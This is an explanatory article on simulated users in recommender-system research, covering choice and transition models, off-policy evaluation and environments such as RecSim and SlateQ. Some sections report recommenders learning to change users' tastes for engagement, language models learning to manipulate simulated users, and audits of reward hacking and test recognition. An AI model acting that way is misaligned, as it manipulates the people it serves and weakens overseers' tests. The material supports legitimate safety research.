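# User simulators in recommender-system research and their lessons for alignment testbeds

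## What a simulated user is and why researchers build one

A recommender system is software that picks items for a particular person, such as videos on a streaming site, products in a shop or stories in a news app. A simulated user is a program that stands in for that person. It receives recommendations, chooses among them and, in some designs, changes its preferences as a result. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, define user simulation as building an agent that can reproduce every action a given user might take while pursuing a given task with a given system. The agent may follow handwritten rules, draw its actions from a probability model or use a model trained on data.

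Recommender researchers build simulated users to test a system before real people use it, and to study effects that take months to appear. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as their designers and users intend, now build them too. One of their concerns is that a system rewarded for pleasing people can sometimes get more reward by changing those people.

### The recommendation loop

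Suppose a video feed has a single user, Ana, who likes woodworking. When she opens the app, the feed uses its records of her past behavior to choose a short list of videos to show her, called a slate. It then adds what she does to its records, which it uses on her next visit. Her response, measured in clicks or minutes watched, is called engagement. The feed's policy is the rule it uses to choose each slate from what it has observed.

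Companies also periodically retrain the policy on the accumulated records, which the feed's earlier choices have shaped. This makes it hard to tell which clicks came from a user's own preferences and which from the recommendations, a problem Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

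Ana's choices depend largely on her interests, satisfaction and mood, which the recommender cannot observe directly. Together, these make up her latent state. To simulate her, a researcher needs a choice model, which gives the probability that she picks each video on a slate, and a transition model, which determines how her latent state changes after each interaction. In *RECSIM*, Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) built a simulation platform from such parts. They also point out that behavior is a poor guide to the latent state. A listener may switch off a song because they dislike it or because the doorbell rang.

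The reward is the number that training tries to raise, here the minutes Ana watches. If r₀ is the reward on this visit, r₁ the reward on the next and so on, a common training objective is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the present visit counts, and the policy is myopic. With γ = 0.9 a minute watched ten visits from now counts for about a third of a minute today; with γ = 0.99 it counts for about nine tenths. How far ahead the objective counts rewards is its horizon. A researcher can set the horizon through the discount factor or through the length of a training episode, the number of visits over which training adds up the reward. Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, but Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a growing trend toward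 optimizing long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

### What logged data leave out

A platform's logs record what past policies showed users and how they responded. If those policies never showed a user named Ana boatbuilding videos, the company can't tell from the logs whether she would watch more if her feed included them. This is the counterfactual problem. The logs contain a user's response to the one slate of recommendations shown on each visit, but not how the user would have responded to other slates.

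Statisticians can recover part of the answer when the old policy chose with some randomness. They give extra weight to the visits on which it happened to do what the new policy would do. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the standard estimate of this kind, inverse propensity weighting:

estimated value = (1/N) Σ wᵢrᵢ

Here rᵢ is the recorded reward on visit i. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the new policy would make the recorded choice, divided by the probability that the old policy would make it. If the old feed showed boatbuilding on one visit in a hundred and the new one would show it on one in two, each boatbuilding visit counts fifty times, as does any chance variation in its reward. *RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018) notes that when the new policy is far from the old, some weights become very large, and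 capping them biases the estimate.

The amount of usable data therefore depends heavily on what the old policy showed. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new policy that recommends only the ten best. A thousand observations from an old policy that concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from one that picked items uniformly at random.

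A further difficulty, which matters more for studying changing preferences, is that some evaluation methods assume from the start that a policy will not change Ana. Douglas and colleagues treat each visit as a separate event and do not model how the user's state changes between visits. *Beyond IPS* (2026), on the evaluation of advertising systems, assumes that the same item shown in the same context draws the same distribution of responses under the old policy and the new. These assumptions are reasonable for choosing tomorrow's home page, but not for studying how a policy affects Ana over time.

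An analyst can instead reweight whole sequences of visits, but the weights for the individual choices then multiply together. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of twenty successive choices, the weight on that sequence is 2²⁰, over a million. Ie and colleagues add that logs from myopic recommenders are unlikely to resemble those from a policy aimed at long-term engagement, so the sequences researchers most want to study are the most likely to be missing from the logs.

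Confounding also biases ordinary accuracy tests. Chaney and colleagues note that scoring a new recommender by how well it predicts logged choices favors systems similar to the one that collected the logs. Evidence from outside simulation supports this. In *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021), Jadidinejad and colleagues used a randomized dataset and found a strong correlation between the deployed model and new models trained or evaluated on the feedback it had gathered.

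### Logs, live experiments and simulation

Researchers who want to know what a policy does to people can reanalyze logs, run an experiment on real users of a deployed system, or simulate users.

| Method | Cost | Risk to users | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis of logs | Low; one dataset can serve many candidate policies | None beyond the original data collection | The likely immediate response to a new policy, if the old one showed similar items often enough |
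| Live experiment | High; a platform can run only a few at once | Real people receive an untested policy | The causal effect on measured behavior, for the users and period of the test |
| Simulation | Low per run, though a realistic simulator takes much work to build | None | What follows from stated assumptions about users, including effects on their latent state |

In *Simulations in Recommender Systems*, Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini (2021), writing from the travel site Booking.com, call live experiments the gold standard because real users interact with the real system. But live experiments need a large user base and carry high stakes, which puts them out of reach of most researchers outside industry, as Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*.

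Live experiments also take a long time to detect slow effects. Ie and colleagues cite live studies in which changes to the quality and number of advertisements altered users' responsiveness over months, and in which more varied recommendations on YouTube produced similarly slow, lasting changes in engagement. If a policy harmed users that slowly, a live experiment would have to keep harming them until the effect could be measured.

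A simulation exposes no real users to the experiment, and a researcher can repeat it exactly. Researchers can also change things in a simulator that a company can't change in a live experiment. Bernardi and colleagues give user preferences and market conditions as examples. But every result depends on the model of the user, so Ie and colleagues did not expect anyone to deploy policies trained on their platform. They offered it as a place to compare algorithms on particular aspects of user behavior, which is a much easier standard to meet than copying a person faithfully.

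### How a system can gain by changing its users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It may change who uses the system, as when inflammatory content drives moderate readers away, or change what the remaining users want.

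An induced preference shift is a change in a user's preferences that the recommender system itself causes. Carroll and colleagues give reasons why such a shift might increase engagement. The catalogue may hold more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how the planning horizon affects what a feed recommends. Ana watches ten minutes of woodworking per visit. She watches only six minutes of celebrity feuds at first, but after five visits of nothing else she acquires the taste and watches twenty minutes every time. A feed that maximizes minutes in the current visit keeps showing her woodworking. For a feed that counts all future visits with discount factor γ, woodworking forever is worth 10/(1 − γ), while switching to the feuds is worth (6 + 14γ⁵)/(1 − γ). Switching is better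 when γ⁵ exceeds 2/7, or when γ is above roughly 0.78. Without discounting, it is better when an episode lasts more than seven visits. In both cases the reward counts only minutes and has no term for Ana's tastes, but with a long enough horizon the feed gets more minutes by changing them.

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would raise performance, and hidden if the learner nonetheless behaves as though the incentive were absent. Myopic training can hide the incentive to change Ana's tastes, because it gives the feed no credit for what she does on later visits. A myopic feed may still shift her tastes by accident, and Carroll and colleagues cite several simulation studies in which myopic recommenders influenced users in systematically undesirable ways. A feed trained over a long horizon will manipulate Ana only if her tastes can be changed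 and it discovers how to change them. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how often this happens on real platforms.

Filter bubbles and homogenization are both distinct from preference shift. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a user sees, attributed to personalization. The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the phrase around 2010. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) also defines it by exposure, with algorithmic filtering leaving the user mainly with content that matches existing beliefs and behavior. Ana's feed could shrink to woodworking while her interests stay just as broad. Homogenization is growing similarity in consumption, either within one user over time or between users, and either can happen without the other. If Ana's feed narrows to woodworking and her neighbor's to football, each person's viewing becomes more uniform, but they watch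 less of the same content.

### Ground truth, and what an alignment testbed is

Suppose Ana watches more feud clips in March than in January. Her tastes may have changed, her favorite woodworker may have stopped posting, or the feed may have moved the clips to the top of the page. Logs and live experiments both record behavior, and the same behavior can come from different preferences.

In a simulation, the program stores the user's preferences. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that has access to every agent's state and passes only part of it to the recommender. A researcher can read the user's preferences before and after a run, or return the same user to the same starting point and run a different policy. Carroll and colleagues gave this as a reason for testing in simulation. They had trained a model to infer preferences from slates and choices alone,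 and they could check its inferences against the true values only with simulated users.

These are true values for a simulated user, however, and Carroll and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their results would carry over to real people. They also say they deliberately chose a setup in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences.

An alignment testbed is similarly a controlled environment, built to reveal whether a system shows a given behavior. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is an early collection of such environments, in which a software agent moves around grids of at most ten by ten cells and collects reward. The researchers grade the agent with a separate performance function that also accounts for safety and that the agent never observes. In a recommender simulation, engagement serves as the visible reward, and the effect on preferences can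 serve as the hidden grade.

More recent testbeds use language models as the agent. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users to study whether the models would learn to manipulate the users. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which an automated agent tests a model through long conversations with simulated users and tools. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

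These tests share the simulation-to-deployment gap, the difference between how a system behaves with simulated users and with real ones. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) observes that a Petri audit is valid only if the model behaves in the invented scenario as it would in real use. Unlike a simple video recommender, a language model may recognize the scenario as a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how distinguishable Petri's transcripts were from real deployment in audits for reward hacking, the exploiting of flaws in how a task is scored. Supplying real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of hacking did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about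 the less realistic audits, at least for that behavior.

### Development since 2017

The study by Chaney and colleagues, posted in 2017 and published the following year, belongs to a line of agent-based work in which many simple simulated users, each with fixed preferences, interact with a recommender that retrains on their choices. In 2018 Rohde and colleagues, most of them at the advertising company Criteo, released RecoGym, which put simulated shoppers into the standard software format for reinforcement learning. RecSim, which Ie and colleagues released from Google in 2019, let researchers configure how a user's state changes, which RecoGym did not.

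RecSim NG followed in 2021, with tools for estimating a user model's parameters from data and for simulating content providers alongside users. *T-RECS* (2021) introduced a general tool for studying the societal effects of recommenders and used it to rerun Chaney and colleagues' experiment.

In 2023, researchers began using large language models (LLMs) to simulate users. In *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a simulator called Agent4Rec, in which an LLM played 1,000 users whose profiles came from real rating records. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) discusses Agent4Rec along with RecAgent, a sandbox for social scenarios.

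By October 2026, researchers were training LLM user simulators on human behavior as well as prompting them to act as users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares the two approaches on 4,000 held-out real conversations, scoring how closely each simulator's criticism of an assistant matches that of the actual users. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains interactive agents in learned simulators and tests, among other things, whether agents succeed about as often with simulated users as with human ones.

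## Choosing the question and writing the simulated user

Before writing any code, a researcher has to decide what claim the simulation should support. The claim may be that a mechanism is possible, for instance that a recommender can narrow people's tastes without anyone intending it. It may also be that one algorithm beats another, or that a new policy will add a certain amount of viewing time. These claims need different kinds of realism, so a simulated user that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

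### Matching realism to the claim

*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares two models from outside computing. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a physical model of San Francisco Bay to find out whether a dam would make the region's water supply more stable. Hydraulic pumps imitated the flow of water, and the engineers calibrated them against measurements from the bay. Their tests suggested that the dam would not improve the water supply and would do disastrous ecological damage downstream. The engineers wanted to know what would happen in one particular bay, so the model had to match that bay in every respect that affected the answer.

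In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of neighborhood segregation, simulated households from two groups sit on a grid, and a household moves when too few of its neighbors belong to its own group. The grid resembles no real city, but the model produces segregated neighborhoods in patterns qualitatively similar to real ones. This supports the claim that the preference is sufficient to cause segregation, because nothing else in the model could have caused it. The model can't be used to estimate how much of the segregation in Chicago comes from such preferences and how much from income or law. As Winecoff and colleagues point out, misguided attempts to make an experiment lifelike can defeat its purpose. If Schelling had added house prices and school districts, there would have been more possible causes of the result.

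Most claims about mechanisms in recommender systems need a model like Schelling's. With such a model, the researcher risks writing the conclusion into the simulated user. In the example of Ana and the celebrity feuds, once her viewing times are fixed, a line of algebra shows that changing her is the better strategy over a long horizon. A simulation is useful when the algebra leaves a question open, such as whether a learning algorithm that starts with no information about Ana will find that strategy.

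Predicting the size of an effect calls for something like the Bay model, with parameters measured on the platform in question. Comparing two algorithms is less demanding, because the absolute numbers can be wrong as long as the ranking is right. The simulated user then has to be realistic in the respects that the two algorithms treat differently. If only one algorithm experiments with new topics, the variation in users' tastes matters a great deal, while the length of the videos hardly matters.

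Ie and colleagues designed RecSim mainly for comparisons of this kind, not as a perfect simulator or a source of policies to deploy. They advised against using its bundled environments as benchmarks, except to study the phenomena those environments isolate. They provided the environments as illustrations and expected other researchers to write their own. When they announced the platform, they described the freedom to model some aspects of behavior and ignore the rest as a strength. They also hoped that companies would use simplified users to share what they knew about real ones without revealing private data.

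### The parts of a simulated user

A RecSim environment has a user model, a document model and a choice model, where a "document" is any item the system can recommend, such as a video or a song. The user model draws each new user at random from a population the researcher specifies. A user's features can be latent, such as interests, satisfaction or personality; visible to the recommender, such as age group; or behavioral, such as session length and visit frequency. The document model draws items in the same way, with visible features such as topic and latent ones such as quality. The user model also contains the transition model.

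The researcher decides separately what the recommender and the user can each observe. The recommender may have data on an item's popularity that the user lacks. The user may see a video's topic before choosing it but learn its quality only by watching. In RecSim, the user's choice depends on their full state and on the document features they can see in advance. What happens afterwards, such as how long the user watches, can also depend on features that were hidden when they chose, so a misleading title can fool a simulated user.

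Each interaction then runs in six steps:

1. The simulator reads the user's full state from the user model and gets a set of candidate documents from the document model.
2. It passes the candidates to the recommender, along with only the observable part of the user's state.
3. The recommender returns a slate, using its current policy.
4. The simulator passes the slate to the choice model, along with the user's full state, latent features included.
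5. The choice model generates the user's response, usually with some randomness.
6. The simulator sends the response to the recommender, which can update its policy, and to the user model, which applies the transition model.

The loop repeats until the session ends, and the simulator then draws a new user. RecSim's first release simulated users one after another and assumed that what happened to one did not affect another's state. A recommender can use what it learned from one user when serving the next, but users cannot recommend videos to each other or argue about them.

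The same structure gives the probability of any particular course of events. For a single visit t, it is the product

p(Dₜ) · p(Aₜ | Dₜ, Hₜ₋₁) · p(cₜ | Aₜ, zₜ₋₁) · p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ) · p(oₜ | zₜ)

where the vertical bar means "given". The factors are:

- p(Dₜ), the probability that this set of candidate documents is available.
- p(Aₜ | Dₜ, Hₜ₋₁), the recommender's policy. It gives the probability of slate Aₜ given the candidates and the history H of everything the recommender has observed so far.
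- p(cₜ | Aₜ, zₜ₋₁), the choice model. It gives the probability that a user in state z makes choice c from that slate.
- p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ), the transition model, which gives the probability of the user's next state.
- p(oₜ | zₜ), the observation model, which determines what the recommender sees of that new state.

For a whole session, RecSim multiplies these products over all visits, along with the probabilities of the user's starting state and of the opening slate and choice. The recommender never sees the latent state z, so the formula sums the results over every sequence of latent states the user might have gone through. If a listener skips a song, she may dislike it in one sequence and be answering the door in another, and both sequences contribute to the probability of the skip.

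The recommender supplies only one of the five factors, the policy. The researcher writes the other four and can replace one without changing the rest. The policy depends on the history H, not the state z, so a recommender must infer a user's mood from her behavior before exploiting it. The transition model includes the whole slate Aₜ as well as the choice, so a researcher can write a user who changes just from seeing headlines she never clicks. Many environments, including the one that follows, leave out that possibility.

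### One step of the SlateQ environment

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, used RecSim to test SlateQ, an algorithm for choosing whole slates to improve long-term engagement. Learning the value of every slate is hard because there are so many. For example, there are 1,140 ways to choose three topics from twenty. SlateQ instead learns a long-term value for each item, then values a slate by averaging its items' values, weighted by the probability that the user will pick each one. This method assumes that items users do not consume have no effect on them.

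The environment has 20 topics, and each document belongs to one of them. Six topics are high quality, with average quality spread between 0 and 3, and fourteen are low quality, with averages between −3 and 0. A user's interest in each topic ranges from −1 (complete indifference) to 1 (full interest). At every step the recommender picks a slate of three documents from ten candidates. Every slate also includes a null item, which represents choosing nothing.

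Suppose Ana's interest is 0.6 in woodworking, 0.2 in astronomy and −0.4 in celebrity feuds, and the slate has one video on each. Her interest in a video is the dot product of her interest vector and the video's topic vector, found by multiplying the two numbers for each topic and adding the results. The astronomy video has a 1 for astronomy and 0 for everything else, so her interest in it is 0.2. A video that was half woodworking and half astronomy would score 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

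The choice model turns these interests into probabilities. In the common logit version, the probability of picking item i is

P(i) = exp(Iᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ)

where I is the interest and the sum runs over the slate, including the null item. If the null item scores 0, the four weights are 1.82 for woodworking, 1.22 for astronomy, 0.67 for the feuds and 1.00 for nothing. They add up to 4.71. Ana therefore picks woodworking 39% of the time, astronomy 26% and the feuds 14%, and she picks nothing 21% of the time. Quality plays no part, because she cannot judge it until she has watched.

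Say Ana picks the astronomy video and its quality turns out to be 2. She began the session with a budget of 200 units of time, and a video uses 4. She then gets back (0.9/3.4) × 4 × satisfaction. Satisfaction in this environment generally combines interest and quality, but Ie and colleagues set it equal to quality alone in their experiments. She therefore gets back about 2.1 units, for a net loss of 1.9. With a video of quality −2, the net loss would be 6.1. If she had picked nothing, she would have lost half a unit. The session ends when the budget runs out, so better videos lead to longer sessions.

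Her interest in astronomy then moves by a step of

y(1 − |I|), with y = 0.3

which comes to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. It moves up with probability (1 + I)/2, or 60%, and down otherwise. Her new interest is either 0.44 or −0.04.

That calculation follows the verbal description of the update. The printed formula, which also appears in the RecSim paper, has an extra factor of −I. For Ana, it gives a "positive change" of −0.048, so her interest most likely falls to 0.152. An interest of exactly zero would never change. Ie and colleagues write that positive interests are more likely to grow than to shrink and that neutral interests change more than entrenched ones, but neither is true of the printed formula. Anyone who rebuilt the environment from the equations alone would get a simulated user that behaves differently from the one described.

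Under the verbal version, the average change in an interest is y(1 − |I|)I, which is positive for topics Ana already likes and negative for those she dislikes. If she watched the feud video, her interest in feuds would fall by 0.07 on average. These users therefore tend to become more extreme in both directions with any recommender, so a researcher who finds polarized tastes at the end of a run needs to compare them with the tastes a random recommender produces.

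Ie and colleagues compared myopic recommenders with ones that weighted engagement equally throughout the session, evaluating each on 5,000 simulated users. Random slates produced 159.2 units of engagement per session, the myopic policies 166.3, and the best long-horizon policy 174.6. The average quality of what users watched was −0.54 under the better-scoring myopic variant and −0.31 under the best long-horizon policy. The researchers simplified these tests by letting the recommender see users' interests directly, so that they could concentrate on how it learned to influence them.

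They also changed how the simulated users chose items, but left in place SlateQ's assumption that users weigh all the items together. The new users read down the slate from the top, giving each position 0.65 times the attention of the one above. SlateQ's best version still beat the myopic policy, but its gain over random slates fell from 9.7% to 4.8%. Because the ranking held despite a wrong assumption about users, the experiment gives reasonable support for the comparison between policies, but the percentage gain should be quoted with caution. A later live test on YouTube also found more engagement with SlateQ than with a myopic policy.

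### Chocolate and kale

Satisfaction in the SlateQ environment takes effect immediately, through the time budget, but on real platforms it can grow or decline over months. To study this slower change, Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019) wrote a very simple simulated user in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*. The recommender can offer two kinds of item. "Chocolate", which represents manipulative, provocative or distracting content, is immediately engaging but lowers engagement over time. "Kale" is less appealing but raises engagement over time.

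The user keeps a running score p of past recommendations. After kale it becomes 0.9p + 1, and after chocolate 0.9p − 1, so old recommendations gradually fade. Satisfaction s is an S-shaped function of the score:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.25p))

Expected engagement is 8s for chocolate and 2s for kale, with random noise added. A new user has p = 0 and s = 0.5, so expected engagement is 4 for chocolate and 1 for kale. One piece of chocolate lowers satisfaction to 0.44, and one serving of kale raises it to 0.56.

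A myopic recommender always serves chocolate, which lowers satisfaction to 0.08 and engagement to 0.6 units per step. Always serving kale raises satisfaction to 0.92 and engagement to 1.8. Repeating a cycle of two kale and one chocolate does better than either, with average engagement of about 2.9. The best policy serves kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate when it is high.

In principle, a reinforcement learner can find this policy by estimating Q-values, the total future engagement that follows from each action at each level of satisfaction. But a single recommendation has little effect on that total because the recommender can make up for it over the next few steps, so the Q-values of chocolate and kale are close together at every level of satisfaction. The recommender also cannot observe satisfaction directly and must estimate it from noisy engagement. When Mladenov and colleagues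 added noise to the satisfaction level the learner received, the two Q-values became almost impossible to tell apart except at the highest levels, and the resulting policies were extremely poor. On a real platform, a policy's influence may play out over 10,000 to 100,000 interactions, so each one has an even smaller effect.

More data does not solve this. If the recommender's summary of a user's history lumps together people who are satisfied and people who are not, its estimates will be wrong however many users it sees. Mladenov and colleagues instead make the difference between actions larger, by having the recommender repeat each action k times before choosing again. A wrong choice then does k steps' worth of damage. If A is the gap between the two Q-values for a single step, the gap for k repetitions is roughly

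A(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

less a correction for how far the user's state drifts in the meantime. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, the multiplier is 4.9. The price is that the recommender reacts more slowly, which costs little if satisfaction changes slowly. In their experiments, repeating actions improved the learned policy by a factor of up to almost two. Charging the recommender a penalty for switching between actions helped less, and too large a penalty made things worse than none. Repetition made the policies nearly as good as if the recommender could see satisfaction exactly, according to Ie and colleagues, who include a version of the environment in RecSim.

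When such an environment is used to test for manipulation, a recommender trained over a long horizon may leave its users' preferences alone because it has nothing to gain by changing them, or because it cannot detect the gain through the noise. Rerunning the test with repeated actions, or with the latent state made visible, would help separate the two explanations.

The environment also shows how much a simulation's conclusion can depend on its transition model. Here the myopic recommender feeds people junk and the far-sighted one gives them something better, because the researchers assumed that junk eventually drives engagement down. The SlateQ environment rewards quality in the same way. With Ana's feuds, the far-sighted feed does the harm, because she watches more of them once she has acquired the taste. Both assumptions are plausible for some content and some people. A general result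 about long horizons would have to hold under both.

### How the user model picks the winner

One of RecSim's case studies shows the same dependence in a comparison of algorithms. Ie and colleagues simulated users with fixed, hidden interests who received one recommendation at a time. The probability of a click rose with the user's interest in the topic and the item's quality. Interest counted for more than quality in the high-affinity version of the environment, while the two mattered about equally in the low-affinity version.

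The greedy recommender knew the choice model and the average interests of the population, and it treated every user as the average user. UCB1, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, starts with no such knowledge. It picks the topic with the highest value of

average click rate + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where n is the number of recommendations so far and nⱼ is the number on topic j. The second term is large for topics it has rarely tried, so it keeps testing them until it has reason to stop. Two versions of Q-learning took part as well, one storing its estimates in a table and the other using a neural network.

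| Recommender | Click rate, low topic affinity | Click rate, high topic affinity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.86% | 14.97% |
| Greedy | 9.59% | 17.56% |
| Q-learning, table | 8.24% | 20.16% |
| Q-learning, neural network | 9.64% | 23.28% |
| UCB1 | 9.76% | 25.17% |

With low affinity, replacing the greedy recommender with UCB1 raises the click rate from 9.59% to 9.76%, which would hardly justify the engineering work. With high affinity, the rate rises from 17.56% to 25.17%, a relative increase of 43%. Learning a person's tastes is worth the wasted recommendations only if those tastes strongly affect clicks. Table-based Q-learning loses to the greedy recommender in one environment and beats it in the other, so a researcher who had simulated only one of these users could have reported either ranking in good faith, depending on which user they chose.

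RecSim makes it easy to guard against this, because a researcher can train a recommender on one kind of simulated user and evaluate it on another. It does not help the researcher decide which kind is more realistic. That requires measuring how strongly interest and quality affect real people's clicks.

### RecSim NG, RecoGym and T-RECS

RecSim NG, the 2021 successor to RecSim, lets researchers estimate such quantities from data. The original platform only runs simulations forward, generating behavior from parameters the researcher sets. RecSim NG can also calculate how probable a recorded sequence of behavior is under the model, so an optimizer can adjust the parameters to make that behavior as probable as possible.

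The records never contain the latent state, so the software has to infer that too. It alternates between sampling latent states that would explain the behavior under the current parameters and improving the parameters given those samples. In a demonstration, Mladenov and colleagues simulated users whose satisfaction rose when slates improved and fell when they worsened, with each user having their own sensitivity to these changes. They then fitted a second model to the resulting data, with satisfaction visible but interests and sensitivities hidden, and recovered the original parameters. This shows that the inference works when the model has the right form, but a model of real users may not have it.

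RecSim NG can also simulate many agents that affect one another. In one example, content providers make more items when people consume their work and fewer when they do not. If the recommender always shows each user the closest match, a provider who was lucky early on can produce more, get more attention and crowd out the others. Users' interests stay fixed in this example, but the catalogue they can choose from changes. RecSim could not represent this because it simulates one user at a time.

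Another of its example users updates interests by a different rule from the SlateQ one:

new interest = old interest + λq(F − old interest) + noise

Here F is the position of the consumed item in the space of topics, q is its quality, from −1 to 1, and λ is the user's sensitivity. Under this RecSim NG rule, a good item moves the user's interests toward it and a bad one moves them away. In the SlateQ environment, quality has no effect on the update, so a user who mildly likes feuds can come to love them however bad the clips are. A researcher studying whether a feed can cultivate a taste for junk would largely rule out that result by choosing the RecSim NG user.

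Mladenov and colleagues still held that a simulation should isolate a particular phenomenon rather than try to reproduce a live system. But they were somewhat more hopeful about deployment than the RecSim team had been, and suggested that the platform might generate training data for live recommenders.

RecoGym addresses a narrower question from online advertising, which is how well shoppers' browsing predicts their clicks on ads. This matters to advertisers because they have far more data on browsing than on ad clicks. RecoGym's simulated shoppers alternate between browsing a store, where the system records what they look at, and visiting other websites, where it can show them ads. Rohde and colleagues made the strength of the connection between browsing and clicks a setting. When the connection is perfect, the products a shopper is most likely to view are also the best ones to advertise.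 As it weakens, browsing history becomes a worse guide and the system needs to learn from ad clicks. Another setting controls how repeated exposure to ads affects the chance of a click, so shoppers can grow tired of an ad. Their probability of buying something once they return to the store is constant, so the system only has to learn how to win clicks.

T-RECS is for studying how recommenders affect society, such as whether they cause filter bubbles or help misinformation spread. Its developers, including Winecoff, surveyed 15 earlier simulation studies and found that 12 relied on independently built software. When studies disagreed, it was hard to tell whether the difference came from their theories or their code. Winecoff and her coauthors replicated two of the studies and found that seemingly minor programming choices could change the outcome. T-RECS provides shared components in ordinary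 Python, so a social scientist can run a basic simulation with a few lines of code and no knowledge of reinforcement learning.

T-RECS stores each user's actual preferences separately from the preferences the algorithm attributes to them, and researchers can track both as the simulation runs. By default, all users act at every step and the recommender learns from all of them together, so researchers can measure whether users' consumption is becoming more alike, which is impossible with only one simulated user. The model can also include content creators, who can adapt what they make to what gets a response. T-RECS can also represent systems without a recommender. One of its test cases reproduces an earlier study of how posts spread on Twitter, where users pass items on to their contacts.

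## Making preferences change and measuring filter bubbles

Researchers who simulate recommenders disagree about filter bubbles. Some have found that the algorithm narrows what people consume. Others have found that people narrow their own consumption, and that the algorithm speeds this up, slows it down or counteracts it. Much of the disagreement comes from two design choices, the rule by which a simulated user's preferences change and the measure of narrowing.

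### Interest that grows with every click

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) give the user a separate interest μ in every item, positive for liking and negative for dislike. The user considers each recommended item on its own and clicks with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−μ))

Each click raises a user's interest μ by a small amount δ, and each pass lowers it by δ. Suppose Ana's interest in woodworking is 0.6 and δ is 0.01. She clicks about 65% of the time, so her interest rises by an average of 0.01 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 0.003, per video. As her interest rises, she clicks more often, and once she clicks almost every time, it rises by nearly 0.01 per video. An interest that starts below zero tends to fall in the same way.

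Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they began. Weakly degenerate interests eventually pass any given distance from the start but may come back in between, while strongly degenerate interests move away permanently. Weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above some threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. Strong degeneracy also requires steps of limited size, and an average step that stays clearly positive when interest is high and clearly negative when it is low.

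Jiang and colleagues drew each item's δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01 in their simulation, so about half the items had a negative δ. For those items a click lowers interest, which drifts back toward zero, so the paper is mistaken when it says that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. The mistake does not affect the main result, because every recommender except a random one soon narrowed the user's top interests to the five items with the strongest reinforcement.

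The study compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a catalogue of 100. The recommender that knew every δ and always showed the items with the highest values changed the user fastest. The second fastest knew the user's current interests exactly, followed by Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms that learn from clicks. Even random recommendations changed the user, though most slowly. The fastest recommender also maximized clicks in the long run, so in this model the best policy for engagement is also the one that changes people most.

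Random exploration usually slows the process, with one exception. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the ranking of the recommender that had access to the user's interests, the process sped up because the noise led the recommender to items with a larger δ. More noise slowed the process again.

Adding new items helps more. In a fixed catalogue, at least one item must keep being recommended forever, so the sure remedy is to keep adding items and limit how often each one appears. When the catalogue grew with the square root of time, random recommendations no longer drove interests ever further. UCB, which shows every new item before repeating old ones, also stopped doing so, apart from a slight upward trend. Thompson sampling needed steady growth, and neither growth rate stopped the two recommenders with inside knowledge. The remedy looks weaker if an "item" stands for a whole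 category, as Jiang and colleagues allow, because a platform can't keep adding topics the way it adds videos.

### Biased assimilation

People often take mixed evidence as support for what they already believe, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) adds this bias to a model of how opinions form among people who mostly know others like themselves. The group polarized, settled into lasting disagreement or reached consensus, depending on how biased its members were. Without the bias, contact with similar people alone did not polarize them.

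Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, apply the idea to recommenders. They represent Ana's tastes as an arrow p of length one and each video as an arrow q of length one. The dot product p · q, which runs from −1 to 1, is her affinity for the video. After she watches it, her tastes become

p + η(p · q)q

rescaled to length one, where η sets how impressionable she is. If she likes the video, p turns toward it. If she dislikes it, p turns away, so a feud clip puts her off feuds even more.

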